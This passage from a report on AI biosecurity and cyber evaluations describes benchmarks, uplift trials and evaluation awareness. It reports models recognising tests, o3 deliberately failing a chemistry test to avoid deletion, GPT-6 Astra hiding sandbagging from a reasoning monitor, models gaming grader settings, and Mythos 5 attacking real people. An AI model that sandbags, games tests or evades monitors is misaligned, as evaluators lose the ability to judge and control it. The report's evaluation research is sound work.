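More tools and computing help only if the model makes full use of them, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that this evaluation awareness had risen quickly, from 1–2% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models searched for the program that would grade them. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models.

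Recent figures are much higher. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. 凤凰网 also relays that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

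The 96% figure measures how often the model raised the possibility of a test, not how often it was convinced or whether the thought changed what it did. To show that the model can tell tests from real use, one would also need the same figure for ordinary conversations, since the model might be just as suspicious there.

A model can also be wrong to suspect that it is in a simulation. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence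 of a failure even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Anthropic has tried to measure whether a model's awareness of being tested affects what it does. In an automated audit of Mythos 5.2's behaviour, an investigator examined signs of the model's internal activity and a judge scored them. Awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the changes in those choices. Without that estimate, readers can't tell whether the audit makes the model look safer than it is.

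*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that varied what models were told about a test. The task offered an obvious way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The result is tentative, since it comes from one task and a couple of days' work.

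Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied agents that met warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted its success rate in opposite directions. This may help explain peralice's result, because the added sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

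Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look better. All six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the wrong purpose for the test.

These experiments examine how models behave, and none measures hazardous knowledge or skill. They are still relevant to dangerous-capability tests because the purpose of a question about weapons is usually easy to guess.

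### Underperforming on purpose

A model can recognise a test without sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) on it, but researchers have seen sandbagging in contrived conditions. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave OpenAI's model o3 a chemistry test along with a hidden note stating that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing set.

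AISI's December 2025 report on AI trends was more reassuring. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the report found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but AISI had no evidence yet that they did so spontaneously. The o3 case falls between prompted and spontaneous sandbagging, because nobody had instructed the model to preserve itself but the researchers had planted a reason to fail.

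Evidence of sandbagging in real dangerous-capability tests is weaker. Anthropic's helpful-only variants underperformed on some biology tasks, but this could have come from leftover refusal training, a side effect of removing refusals, or sandbagging, and the scores alone can't distinguish between them. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging, but it monitored the model's use inside the company, so this doesn't explain the low biology scores. There is good evidence that current models recognize tests, but the clear examples of sandbagging come from experiments designed to produce it.

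The o3 case was easy to identify because the model had found the right answers first. Testers may get fewer clues like that as models get better at solving problems without writing out their working. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best model it had tested.

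Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures for how often they leave content out in normal use. OpenAI has found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when they have information that they are being monitored.

Anthropic considers Mythos 5.1 one of the best models it has tested at controlling its written reasoning, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they expected. Finding no sign of sandbagging in a model's reasoning should therefore reassure testers less than it did a year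 ago.

Developers can look for evidence outside obvious tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and real use, simulated deployment, and audits that look for failures. This approach is more useful for checking how a model behaves than for measuring how well it could help make a weapon, because a developer can't wait for someone to try to make one with it.

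Harmless tasks avoid part of the problem. The RNA task doesn't reveal what the scores measure, and little in it suggests a connection with weapons, so a tendency to hold back on hazardous biology is less likely to affect the result. The model could still recognise the task as a test.

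## Question sets and automated tasks

Once someone has written an automated test, a program can run it on each new model without human participants. The program gives the model questions or a task, usually several times, and scores the results, so testers can have figures within days. The simplest tests are multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects. More realistic ones cover practical laboratory problems, knowledge that only a few specialists have, and tasks the model must carry out on a computer.

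### Multiple-choice knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that guesses would score about 25%. OpenAI ran 400 of the questions in September 2026 and reported a score of 84.8% for both GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave no score for human experts.

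OpenAI used WMDP to test whether GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol could hide sandbagging. Both models' scores dropped to 68.9% when OpenAI told them to do badly. When OpenAI also told GPT-6 Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers the model seemed to have got wrong on purpose. The monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

A high score on WMDP is weak evidence that a model could help someone make a weapon. The model only has to recognise the right answer among four, whereas someone working in a laboratory has to figure out what to ask and has no list of answers to choose from. OpenAI relied on tests of laboratory problem-solving rather than WMDP to decide GPT-6 Astra's biological rating, because it thinks practical know-how is one of the main things a novice lacks.

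### Practical laboratory questions

The best known of these is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 expert virologists helped create its 322 questions. Each question describes a laboratory situation in detail, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

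SecureBio gave questions from the test to 36 virology experts, who averaged 22.1%. The scoring is strict, because an answer counts only if it gets every statement in the question right. A question with four statements has 16 possible selections and one with ten has 1,024, so guessing rarely works. Someone who judges each statement correctly 78% of the time would get a six-statement question right only about 22% of the time, if the judgements were independent. On the same assumptions, Mythos 5.1's score of 58% corresponds to judging about 91% of statements correctly.

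Other leading models score in the same range. In April, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, making it the first OpenAI model to beat every expert who had taken the test. By November, SecureBio had measured GPT-6.2 Astra at about 61%. The model did equally well on a new version that SecureBio had made harder to pass by shortcuts, which suggests that its score doesn't depend much on them.

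Small differences between published scores may come from how testers treat refusals. OpenAI reports 55.8% for GPT-6 Astra, or 63.1% if refusals count as correct answers, a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. The gap implies that the model refused about 7% of the questions. SecureBio excludes refused questions, which would raise OpenAI's score to about 60%. In its own tests of a pre-release version, SecureBio got 57.8%.

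A score of 58% doesn't show that a novice using Mythos 5.1 could do a virologist's work. The experts scored only 22%, yet they can run experiments, where they can watch what happens, repeat a step or ask a colleague. The score therefore measures something narrower than the ability to do the work.

Whoever wrote each question has already recognised that something needs explaining, picked out the relevant details and listed the possible answers. A novice might not notice the problem, or might leave out an important detail when describing it to the model. About two in five of the model's answers would still contain a mistake, and a novice would have trouble telling which.

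*The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025), a talk by a SecureBio researcher, points out that the VCT covers only single exchanges. A real project might need hundreds over months, with the results of one experiment affecting the next. The test also leaves out general molecular biology and openly hazardous material, so it covers only some of the knowledge an attacker would need. A high score makes it plausible that a model could help a novice troubleshoot, but testers need trials with people to find out whether it does.

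OpenAI uses the VCT and three other laboratory tests to judge whether a model has reached the company's High threshold. It compares the model with a strong expert, usually one at about the 80th percentile.

| Test | What the questions cover | Expert score used for comparison | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Virology experiments | 31% (36 experts) | 55.8% | 63.1% |
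| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 questions on errors in well-known published procedures | 54% (19 experts) | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 questions on know-how that people mostly learn by experience | 80% (the experts' most common answers) | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 questions on errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (12 experts) | 48.4% | 63.5% |

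OpenAI counts three of these four results as above its thresholds. The tacit-knowledge result depends on how refusals are scored. The scores are equivalent to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals out of 60, so the model falls well short of the experts if refusals count as failures and beats them if refusals count as successes. Leaving the refusals out gives about 86%, which is also above the threshold, but the questions the model refused may have been harder than the rest.

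Oddly, the one test on which GPT-6 Astra fell short covers procedures that anyone can look up. The experts scored much higher on that test than on TroubleshootingBench, while the model scored slightly lower. A model's strengths don't follow the same pattern as a person's, so whether a model beats experts on one set of questions is a poor guide to how it will do on another.

### Knowledge that few people have

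World-Class Bio, SecureBio's 96-question test of niche biology, is closer to the threat described in CB-2. The model writes its own answers, and a rubric lists the points each answer must contain and the errors it must avoid. The model therefore gets no help from a list of options, but someone still has to decide in advance what a good answer looks like.

GPT-5.5 beat all the human experts except one, who had answered only two questions. SecureBio often gives an expert only some of the questions in a test, usually because nobody specialises in everything, so a claim that a model is "better than every expert" can be based on small samples. The result is still impressive, because each expert could be tested on familiar subjects while the model had to answer every question.

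SecureBio recorded 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but GPT-6 Astra scored 61.6% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower still. Newer models have done worse on this test while improving on the VCT. Changes in training might explain this, or the models may have refused different questions, so that SecureBio scored them on different sets. Scores are still low enough for the test to show an improvement.

A good score on World-Class Bio would not by itself put a model over the CB-2 threshold, because a model could know many obscure facts without being any better at choosing which project to pursue.

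### Tasks for an agent

Agent tests give a model tools, such as a programming environment and web search, and have it produce something that a program can check. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three such tasks: designing pieces of DNA that fit together into a longer sequence, writing a program for a laboratory robot that handles liquids, and getting around the screening of DNA orders.

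Liu and colleagues also paid biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience $200 for each task they finished. The biologists averaged 0.33 out of 1 on the design task, 0.20 on the robot task and 0.22 on the screening task. Not counting refusals, every model did better than the median expert on all three tasks. Some models got perfect scores on the design and robot tasks, which have published methods to follow. The models did worst on the screening task, where they had to come up with their own approach.

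The experts had at most five hours for each task and averaged nearly five hours per attempt, or 175 hours in total, so many of them probably ran out of time. Some of their mistakes were in programming rather than biology, although the researchers corrected simple slips before scoring. The models' advantage may therefore come partly from writing code quickly, which matters if an attacker needs code but is weaker evidence of how well the models understand biology.

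The researchers also checked whether success on the robot task carried over to a real laboratory. They had OpenAI's older model o4-mini-high write programs for a robot doing a routine, harmless DNA assembly. A person set up the equipment, told the model where everything was and passed on error messages until the program ran. All three attempts worked. The model did better than in simulation, probably because of this feedback. On this one step, it could do more with a little help than the automated test had shown.

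Anthropic uses two longer virology tasks in which the model has to plan a process from beginning to end. It considers a score above 0.80 notable and reports scores of 0.81 and 0.87 for Mythos 5.1. In SecureBio's ReproBAIT test, an agent reads the scientific paper behind a biological AI tool and tries to build a working copy, which is then compared with the original. The railfree version of GPT-6.2 Astra reached 77.9% to 106.6% of the published performance, depending on the task, so at least one copy outperformed the original.

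ReproBAIT scores also depend on which tools are in the test. In June, SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of published performance on average. When SecureBio later compared it with GPT-6 Astra on six tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 69% and GPT-6 Astra 83%. Comparing GPT-6 Astra's score with GPT-5.6 Sol's June score would hide most of the 14-point difference between the models on the same tasks.

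### A test that Anthropic no longer trusts

A program can only check whether an answer meets the conditions written into it. If those conditions don't match what would work in reality, the score can be precise and still mean very little. Because of this proxy problem, Anthropic has given up on one of its three CB-1 tests, the one on DNA-order screening.

On this test, Mythos 5.1 met all the grading criteria for one of ten targets. That fell well short of Anthropic's threshold for even a low level of concern, which is success on all ten targets with at least one method. But Anthropic increasingly doubts that the scores meaningfully indicate whether the designs would work biologically. The automatic grading may reject some approaches that could work and accept others that would not. Anthropic published the result for completeness and plans to retire the test.

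Because the grader can mark answers too high or too low, the score of one in ten is neither reassuring nor alarming. SecureBio has moved to a more advanced version of the test, but practicality is still hard to judge. GPT-6 Astra produced the first answer to get full marks on that version, but SecureBio's experts examined the answer and had doubts about its efficiency and reliability.

OpenAI retired a protein test after finding that some versions of a model had used the name of a setting in the test software to infer how many correct answers to look for. It also dropped a DNA-design test that used another AI model's predictions as the correct answers. A language model could have raised its score by copying the other model's mistakes.

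### When scores stop being useful

Cai said in December 2025 that many biology tests were already "pretty much saturated". Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined the tests used by eight AI companies and found that the same was true of publicly described benchmarks, including those intended to measure practical laboratory skill. OpenAI is now considering retiring two of its four High tests, TroubleshootingBench and the one on tacit knowledge.

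If an older model scored 97% on a biology test and a new one scores 98%, the new model may be much better at biology, but the test has no harder questions to reveal the difference. A developer who concluded from these scores that the risk hadn't changed could be badly wrong. The highest achievable score may also be below 100%, because some questions are faulty. When OpenAI reviewed one of its AI research tests, it found problems that no model could have solved under the test conditions.

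A test can stop supporting a finding of safety well before then. The usual argument for safety is that an attacker would need a certain ability and the model doesn't have it. A low score supports that argument if testers have tried hard enough to raise it. Once the model reaches expert level, the argument fails, and the developer needs another reason to think the model is safe. The VCT still has plenty of room for higher scores and can show that one model is better than another, but no one can use a score of 61% to argue that a model lacks expert-level troubleshooting knowledge.

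Passing the test doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because an attacker would need many other things as well. None of the tests developers use could ever prove that, and most can no longer rule the danger out. Anthropic calls its automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" for judging its most capable models.

### Why cybersecurity is different

In cybersecurity, testers can have a model attempt the actual harmful task, so they don't have to estimate how much a written answer would have helped. They still have to contain the model, as the July break-in at Hugging Face showed.

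In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. It confirmed that rating in September, and much of the evidence came from attacks on real software. OpenAI gave the model the source code of a widely used browser, standard research tools and a goal. Experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours the model had found previously unknown flaws and used them to take control outside the browser's protective sandbox. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they told the model to attack the public version. It succeeded in another 12 hours. It also broke through an operating system's defences in less than 12 hours.

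The first browser test was less realistic than the experts had thought, but they could fix this by running it again on the real product. By contrast, biologists who doubt whether a computer score reflects what would happen in a laboratory may need months of work to check, and they can't responsibly check the most dangerous tasks at all.

Cyber question sets and exercises have the same problems as biological ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws, even at its lowest reasoning effort setting. OpenAI thinks the score may be too high because the model had learned about old flaws in training. OpenAI built a new version using only flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, and the model still scored much higher than GPT-5.6 Sol.

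Direct tests also require judgement. Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and the model solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Someone had to decide whether the browser and operating-system results met OpenAI's Critical threshold, which refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", though the disagreement was at least about how to describe attacks that had worked.

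### From a score to a risk

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews what biosecurity tests of AI models measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. Stephen Turner is a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has spent about 15 years in or near biodefence. Many organisations are now building good tests, but he regards connecting their measurements to real-world risk as work still to be done.

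Testers measure abilities separately, which is part of the difficulty. SecureBio designs each test to measure one ability, and Cai hopes that a collection of them can cover the steps needed for a particular kind of attack. Combining the scores is hard because the same scores can be consistent with very different chances of completing an attack. Suppose an attack had ten steps and a model gave adequate help with each one 90% of the time. If every step had to work at the first attempt, and success at one step didn't affect the others, the chance of completing all ten would be about 35%. If the attacker could recognise each failure and try once more, it would be about 90%.

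Question sets don't measure an attacker's ability to recognise a failure, access to materials and equipment, physical skill, or chance of getting caught. Some of these may matter more than anything the model can contribute. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) made a related criticism, calling for more precise threat models and for experiments with clear controls and realistic conditions. Better question sets can help with the threat models by showing which steps a model might assist with, but realistic experiments need human participants.

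There is still a good case for running the cheap tests. SecureBio publishes a dashboard with more than three years of results from nine companies' models, all tested with the same settings. A sudden jump in several scores would be a reason to look more closely before anyone had organised a trial, and a steady rise gives developers some idea of when they will need stronger safeguards. The tests are also useful for models that aren't at the frontier, for which Anthropic sometimes skips uplift trials because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment.

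This only works if testers keep replacing tests that have become too easy for models. OpenAI now has four tests for its Critical biological threshold. In each, the model tries to predict the results of real experiments. Three are new and use unpublished results. GPT-6 Astra scored below the threshold on all of them. On one, about how small changes affect a human protein, its best score was 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI acknowledges that the thresholds for the new tests were difficult to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. They are reasonable points at which to start worrying, but nobody yet knows how much more dangerous a model scoring 0.61 would be than one scoring 0.59.

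## Trials and expert exercises with people

A model may answer laboratory questions better than most virologists but be little help to a beginner doing the lab work. Researchers run uplift trials to measure how much a model helps people. Developers also have experts work with a model and judge how much it helps, which is quicker but depends more on opinion.

### How an uplift trial works

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published laboratory trial, which took place in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had eight weeks to learn a series of laboratory tasks, with or without large language models (LLMs).

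The researchers recruited adults around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. Everyone received the same four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group.

An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to have access to models and 76 to have only the internet. If participants had chosen their own group, the more motivated or able ones might have picked the models, and no one could have separated the effect of their motivation or ability from that of the models.

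Both groups could use search engines, online textbooks and videos. The model group also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet group, and blocked email and messaging for everyone so that nobody could ask an expert. Four people in the internet group later said they had occasionally used AI tools for the study, but excluding those four people from the analysis didn't change the conclusions.

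Hong and colleagues chose five tasks as a stand-in for weapons work: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring an RNA sample. Together these resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but the materials were non-hazardous and the tasks were independent of one another. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included things they didn't need.

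Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed the groups together before handing them over, so the people who measured the results didn't know which group a sample came from. Participants knew which group they were in, which is hard to avoid because there is no placebo for a chatbot.

Hong and colleagues also registered their main outcome before the trial began, and their analysis plan before they learned who had been in which group. This stops researchers from running many comparisons and reporting whichever looks best. They lowered the pass mark for producing the virus after the trial ended, because they had given participants too little material to reach the original mark, but they did so before seeing results by group.

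### Differences, ratios and odds

Evaluators can report uplift as the difference between two success rates or as their ratio, and these can give quite different impressions. Suppose 2 in 100 people complete a hard task with the internet and 6 in 100 complete it with a model. The difference is only 4 percentage points, but the ratio is 3. On an easier task, success might rise from 50 in 100 to 70 in 100, which is a difference of 20 points but a ratio of only 1.4.

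The difference shows how many more people would succeed with the model. If 1,000 people tried each task, the model would add 40 successes on the hard one and 200 on the easier one. The ratio shows how much the model multiplies people's chance of success, so it's useful for updating an existing estimate of risk. Neither is enough without the starting rate, so a good report of a trial gives the success rates both with and without the model.

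Some researchers use a third measure, the odds ratio. The odds of success are the number of successes for each failure. In the easier task, the odds rise from 1 (50:50) to about 2.3 (70:30), so the odds ratio is about 2.3, even though people are only 1.4 times as likely to succeed. The odds ratio is close to the ordinary ratio when success is rare, and the difference grows as success becomes more common.

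### Trials on a computer

In the early trials, people wrote plans. In 2024 RAND, a research institute, compared plans for biological attacks written with and without the language models of the time and found no significant difference. OpenAI ran a similar study with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Experts with access to GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a 10-point scale than experts without it, and students with access scored 0.25 points higher than students without it, but OpenAI could not rule out that these differences were due to chance.

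*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, has much more striking results. Novices were given eight sets of biology tasks to do on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The paper reports that those with access to models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. The 95% interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, was 2.63 to 6.87, all far above the value of 1 that would mean no effect.

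The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold, from about 5% to over 17%. Starting from 5%, the ends of the interval correspond to accuracy of about 12% and 27%. Even 12% would be a large improvement, though most answers would still be wrong.

On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, above the experts' average of about 22%. Novices with models also beat the experts on two of the three other sets that had expert scores. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to an hour and a half on the VCT. The study is therefore better evidence that models help novices than that they raise them to expert level.

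The study also used only ten people, none with a scientific background, to answer the questions in six of its eight sets. They had access to models for some tasks and not for others. Comparing each person with themselves controls for differences in ability, but ten people are a narrow sample however many questions they answer. Another 47 people with scientific and programming backgrounds did the longer coding tasks, and the researchers assigned only this group at random.

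On one long virology task, people with models did no better than people with internet access but no models, scoring 53.4% against 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the main research paper they needed. They suspect that this removed much of the models' advantage, because participants no longer had to find the right source. They also accidentally omitted a required part from the instructions, so this result is less certain than the others. If their explanation is right, a model's uplift depends a good deal on how well informed the comparison group is.

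The researchers found that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. This figure is rough because it comes from software that labelled participants' written comments. The same software recorded model refusals for 22% of participants in the internet-only condition, who weren't supposed to have access to a model.

### The laboratory trial

By early 2025, models were doing well enough on biology questions to make a laboratory trial seem urgent. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and had a researcher working on the trial, recalls that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Nobody knew how much this ability would help novices do laboratory work.

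The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models completed all three, compared with five who had only the internet. Hong and colleagues counted everyone they had assigned to a group, including the 25 who left early or missed too many sessions.

| Task | Internet only (of 76) | With models (of 77) | Difference in success rate | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
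|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 59 | 63 | +4.2 points | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing cells | 42 | 53 | +13.6 points | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 14 | 12 | −2.8 points | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 9 | 14 | +6.3 points | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 5 | 8 | +3.8 points | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three central tasks | 5 | 4 | −1.4 points | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

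How the tasks in the table compare depends on the measure. The RNA task has the largest ratio, 1.58, though only three more people succeeded with models than without. Growing cells has a smaller ratio, but 11 more people succeeded with models. Every interval includes 1, so none of these results is statistically significant by itself.

The evidence that models helped people grow cells is somewhat better. The model group succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, a statistically significant difference. But the researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks, which makes it more likely that one result would look significant by chance.

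Models also seem to have helped people get started. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that more people in the model group had reached every step except the final step of assembling DNA. A person who gets further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen, so the success rates alone may miss some of the benefit. But an attacker would still have to finish every necessary step.

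### Where the figure of 1.42 comes from

The 1.42 figure that Anthropic has cited comes from this trial. Hong and colleagues got it from a statistical model they fitted after seeing the results. The model combines all five tasks, allows for differences in task difficulty and people's skill, and predicts the effect on a typical task of the same kind. The observed ratio for the trial's main outcome was 0.79.

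This is a sensible way to use sparse data, because five tasks together can show a pattern even when the result for each is unclear. The 95% interval is still wide. It runs from 0.74, which would mean that having models makes a person about a quarter less likely to succeed at a typical task, to 2.62, which would mean it makes them more than two and a half times as likely to succeed. The researchers estimate an 85.5% probability that models help at all.

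The trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't make novices five or ten times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but its results are consistent with no help, a modest benefit or a doubling. The "not significant" result therefore doesn't show that the models had no effect.

The main reason was low statistical power. Power is the chance that a trial will produce a significant result if a real effect of a given size exists, and it depends on how many people take part and how often they succeed. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the central tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given the trial 90% power.

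The tasks turned out to be much harder. Only nine of the 153 people completed all three, and if one more person in the model group had done so, the groups would have been nearly equal. The researchers calculate that, with so few successes, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

A smaller pilot also had little chance of measuring the effect of using a model, because it had only ten participants. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes how employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience attempted a routine task with harmless bacteria. Those with a model seemed to do somewhat better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The study could still show how to run such a trial.

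### Why the two 2026 results seem to disagree

The ranges for the two large studies can't be compared directly, because the computer study's is for an odds ratio and the laboratory trial's is for a ratio of success rates. That they almost touch, at 2.62 and 2.63, is a coincidence. The computer study still shows a large benefit and the laboratory trial at most a moderate one, even though both used models from about the same time.

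The obvious explanation is that a model can answer a question for someone but can't grow cells for them. In the computer study, models working alone often scored higher than novices using models. On one set of molecular biology questions, for instance, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%. Novices could therefore have improved their scores on many tasks by copying the model's answer.

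In the laboratory trial, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Watching someone handle cells may be more useful than reading a description. About 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to a model, and people who used models more weren't clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

Novices also have trouble recognising bad advice. In the computer study, participants who had models and said they were 100% confident averaged about 45% accuracy. A wrong answer on a question set only loses points, but in a laboratory a person could spend days following wrong instructions before finding out.

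Bad advice seems to have mattered more in the laboratory trial than its authors first realised. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* on work by SecureBio and RAND that examined participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They concentrated on the DNA task, where people first had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them. This part needs no manual skill, so a language model ought to be most useful here.

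Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people in the model group had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 finished the task, a success rate of 41%. Practical skill had looked like the main obstacle in the original analysis, because 56 people in the group had requested the correct materials and only 12 of them, or 21%, had finished. But many of the 56 had also requested incorrect pieces and then used those.

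The 41% is probably higher than the rate the whole group would have reached with perfect advice, because the people who made the right choices may also have been better at laboratory work. Even so, the reanalysis suggests that newer models could help more people succeed. A better chatbot might not have helped much if nearly all the failures came from a lack of manual skill, but it should help if wrong advice caused many of them, and the reanalysis found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. Only another trial could show how many more people would succeed.

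Some biosecurity researchers think people overestimate how much the difficulty of laboratory work prevents misuse. Jia, Bostock and Mak, scientists at SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (October 2026) that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial provides some evidence for this view and some against it. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells in eight weeks, but 144 of the 153 participants didn't complete the central tasks despite having a fully equipped laboratory.

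The trial was easier than a real attempt in other ways. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, hide what they were doing or combine the tasks into one project. But they could work only during four-hour sessions, couldn't study at home and couldn't ask another person for help. These differences affect how often people succeed, and they could make the uplift from a model larger or smaller.

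### What people expected, and what a larger effect would mean

Experts and people with strong forecasting records had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the central tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, respectively. The forecasters had overestimated both how easy the tasks were and how much the models would help. Active Site, which ran the trial, describes the results in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, as a snapshot of mid-2025 and a baseline for later trials.

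The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift. A person who can do the laboratory work still has to want to cause harm, get the materials and avoid being caught, which may be why the forecasters expected the risk to rise by less than the uplift.

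That estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it is a useful example of a step that most trials leave out. A developer who learns that a model doubles novices' success at a harmless task still has to decide how much more likely this makes an attack. If forecasters commit to an answer before the results come in, the developer has less room to choose a convenient one afterwards.

### Trials with trained biologists

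Novices are the easiest people to recruit, but people with a few years of training may be a greater concern. They can ask a model better questions, spot more of its errors and carry out its suggestions. They also have less to learn, so a model could help them either more or less than it helps novices. In OpenAI's 2024 study, the experts gained more from the model than the students did.

Anthropic has run trials in which biologists with PhD-level training write a detailed plan for a difficult virology task. Graders score the plans and look for errors that would make them fail. In 2025, participants using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as people with only the internet. This ratio compares scores on written plans. It doesn't mean that participants were twice as likely to succeed in a laboratory, because a plan can score well and still contain a mistake that makes it useless.

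Anthropic repeated the trial for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Participants with the model again did significantly better than those with the internet alone, but no one produced a plan that the graders considered fully workable. Together, these results suggest that models from late 2025 and early 2026 made trained people noticeably better at planning, but that the plans still needed an expert to find their flaws.

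It is unknown whether trained people would fix such errors once they started work. As of May 2026, no published laboratory trial appears to have tested uplift for people with substantial laboratory experience. This is a serious gap, because CB-1 is about people who already have some technical training. Only 22 of the 153 participants in the laboratory trial are recorded as having a bachelor's or master's degree in any subject, and the researchers had excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant practice.

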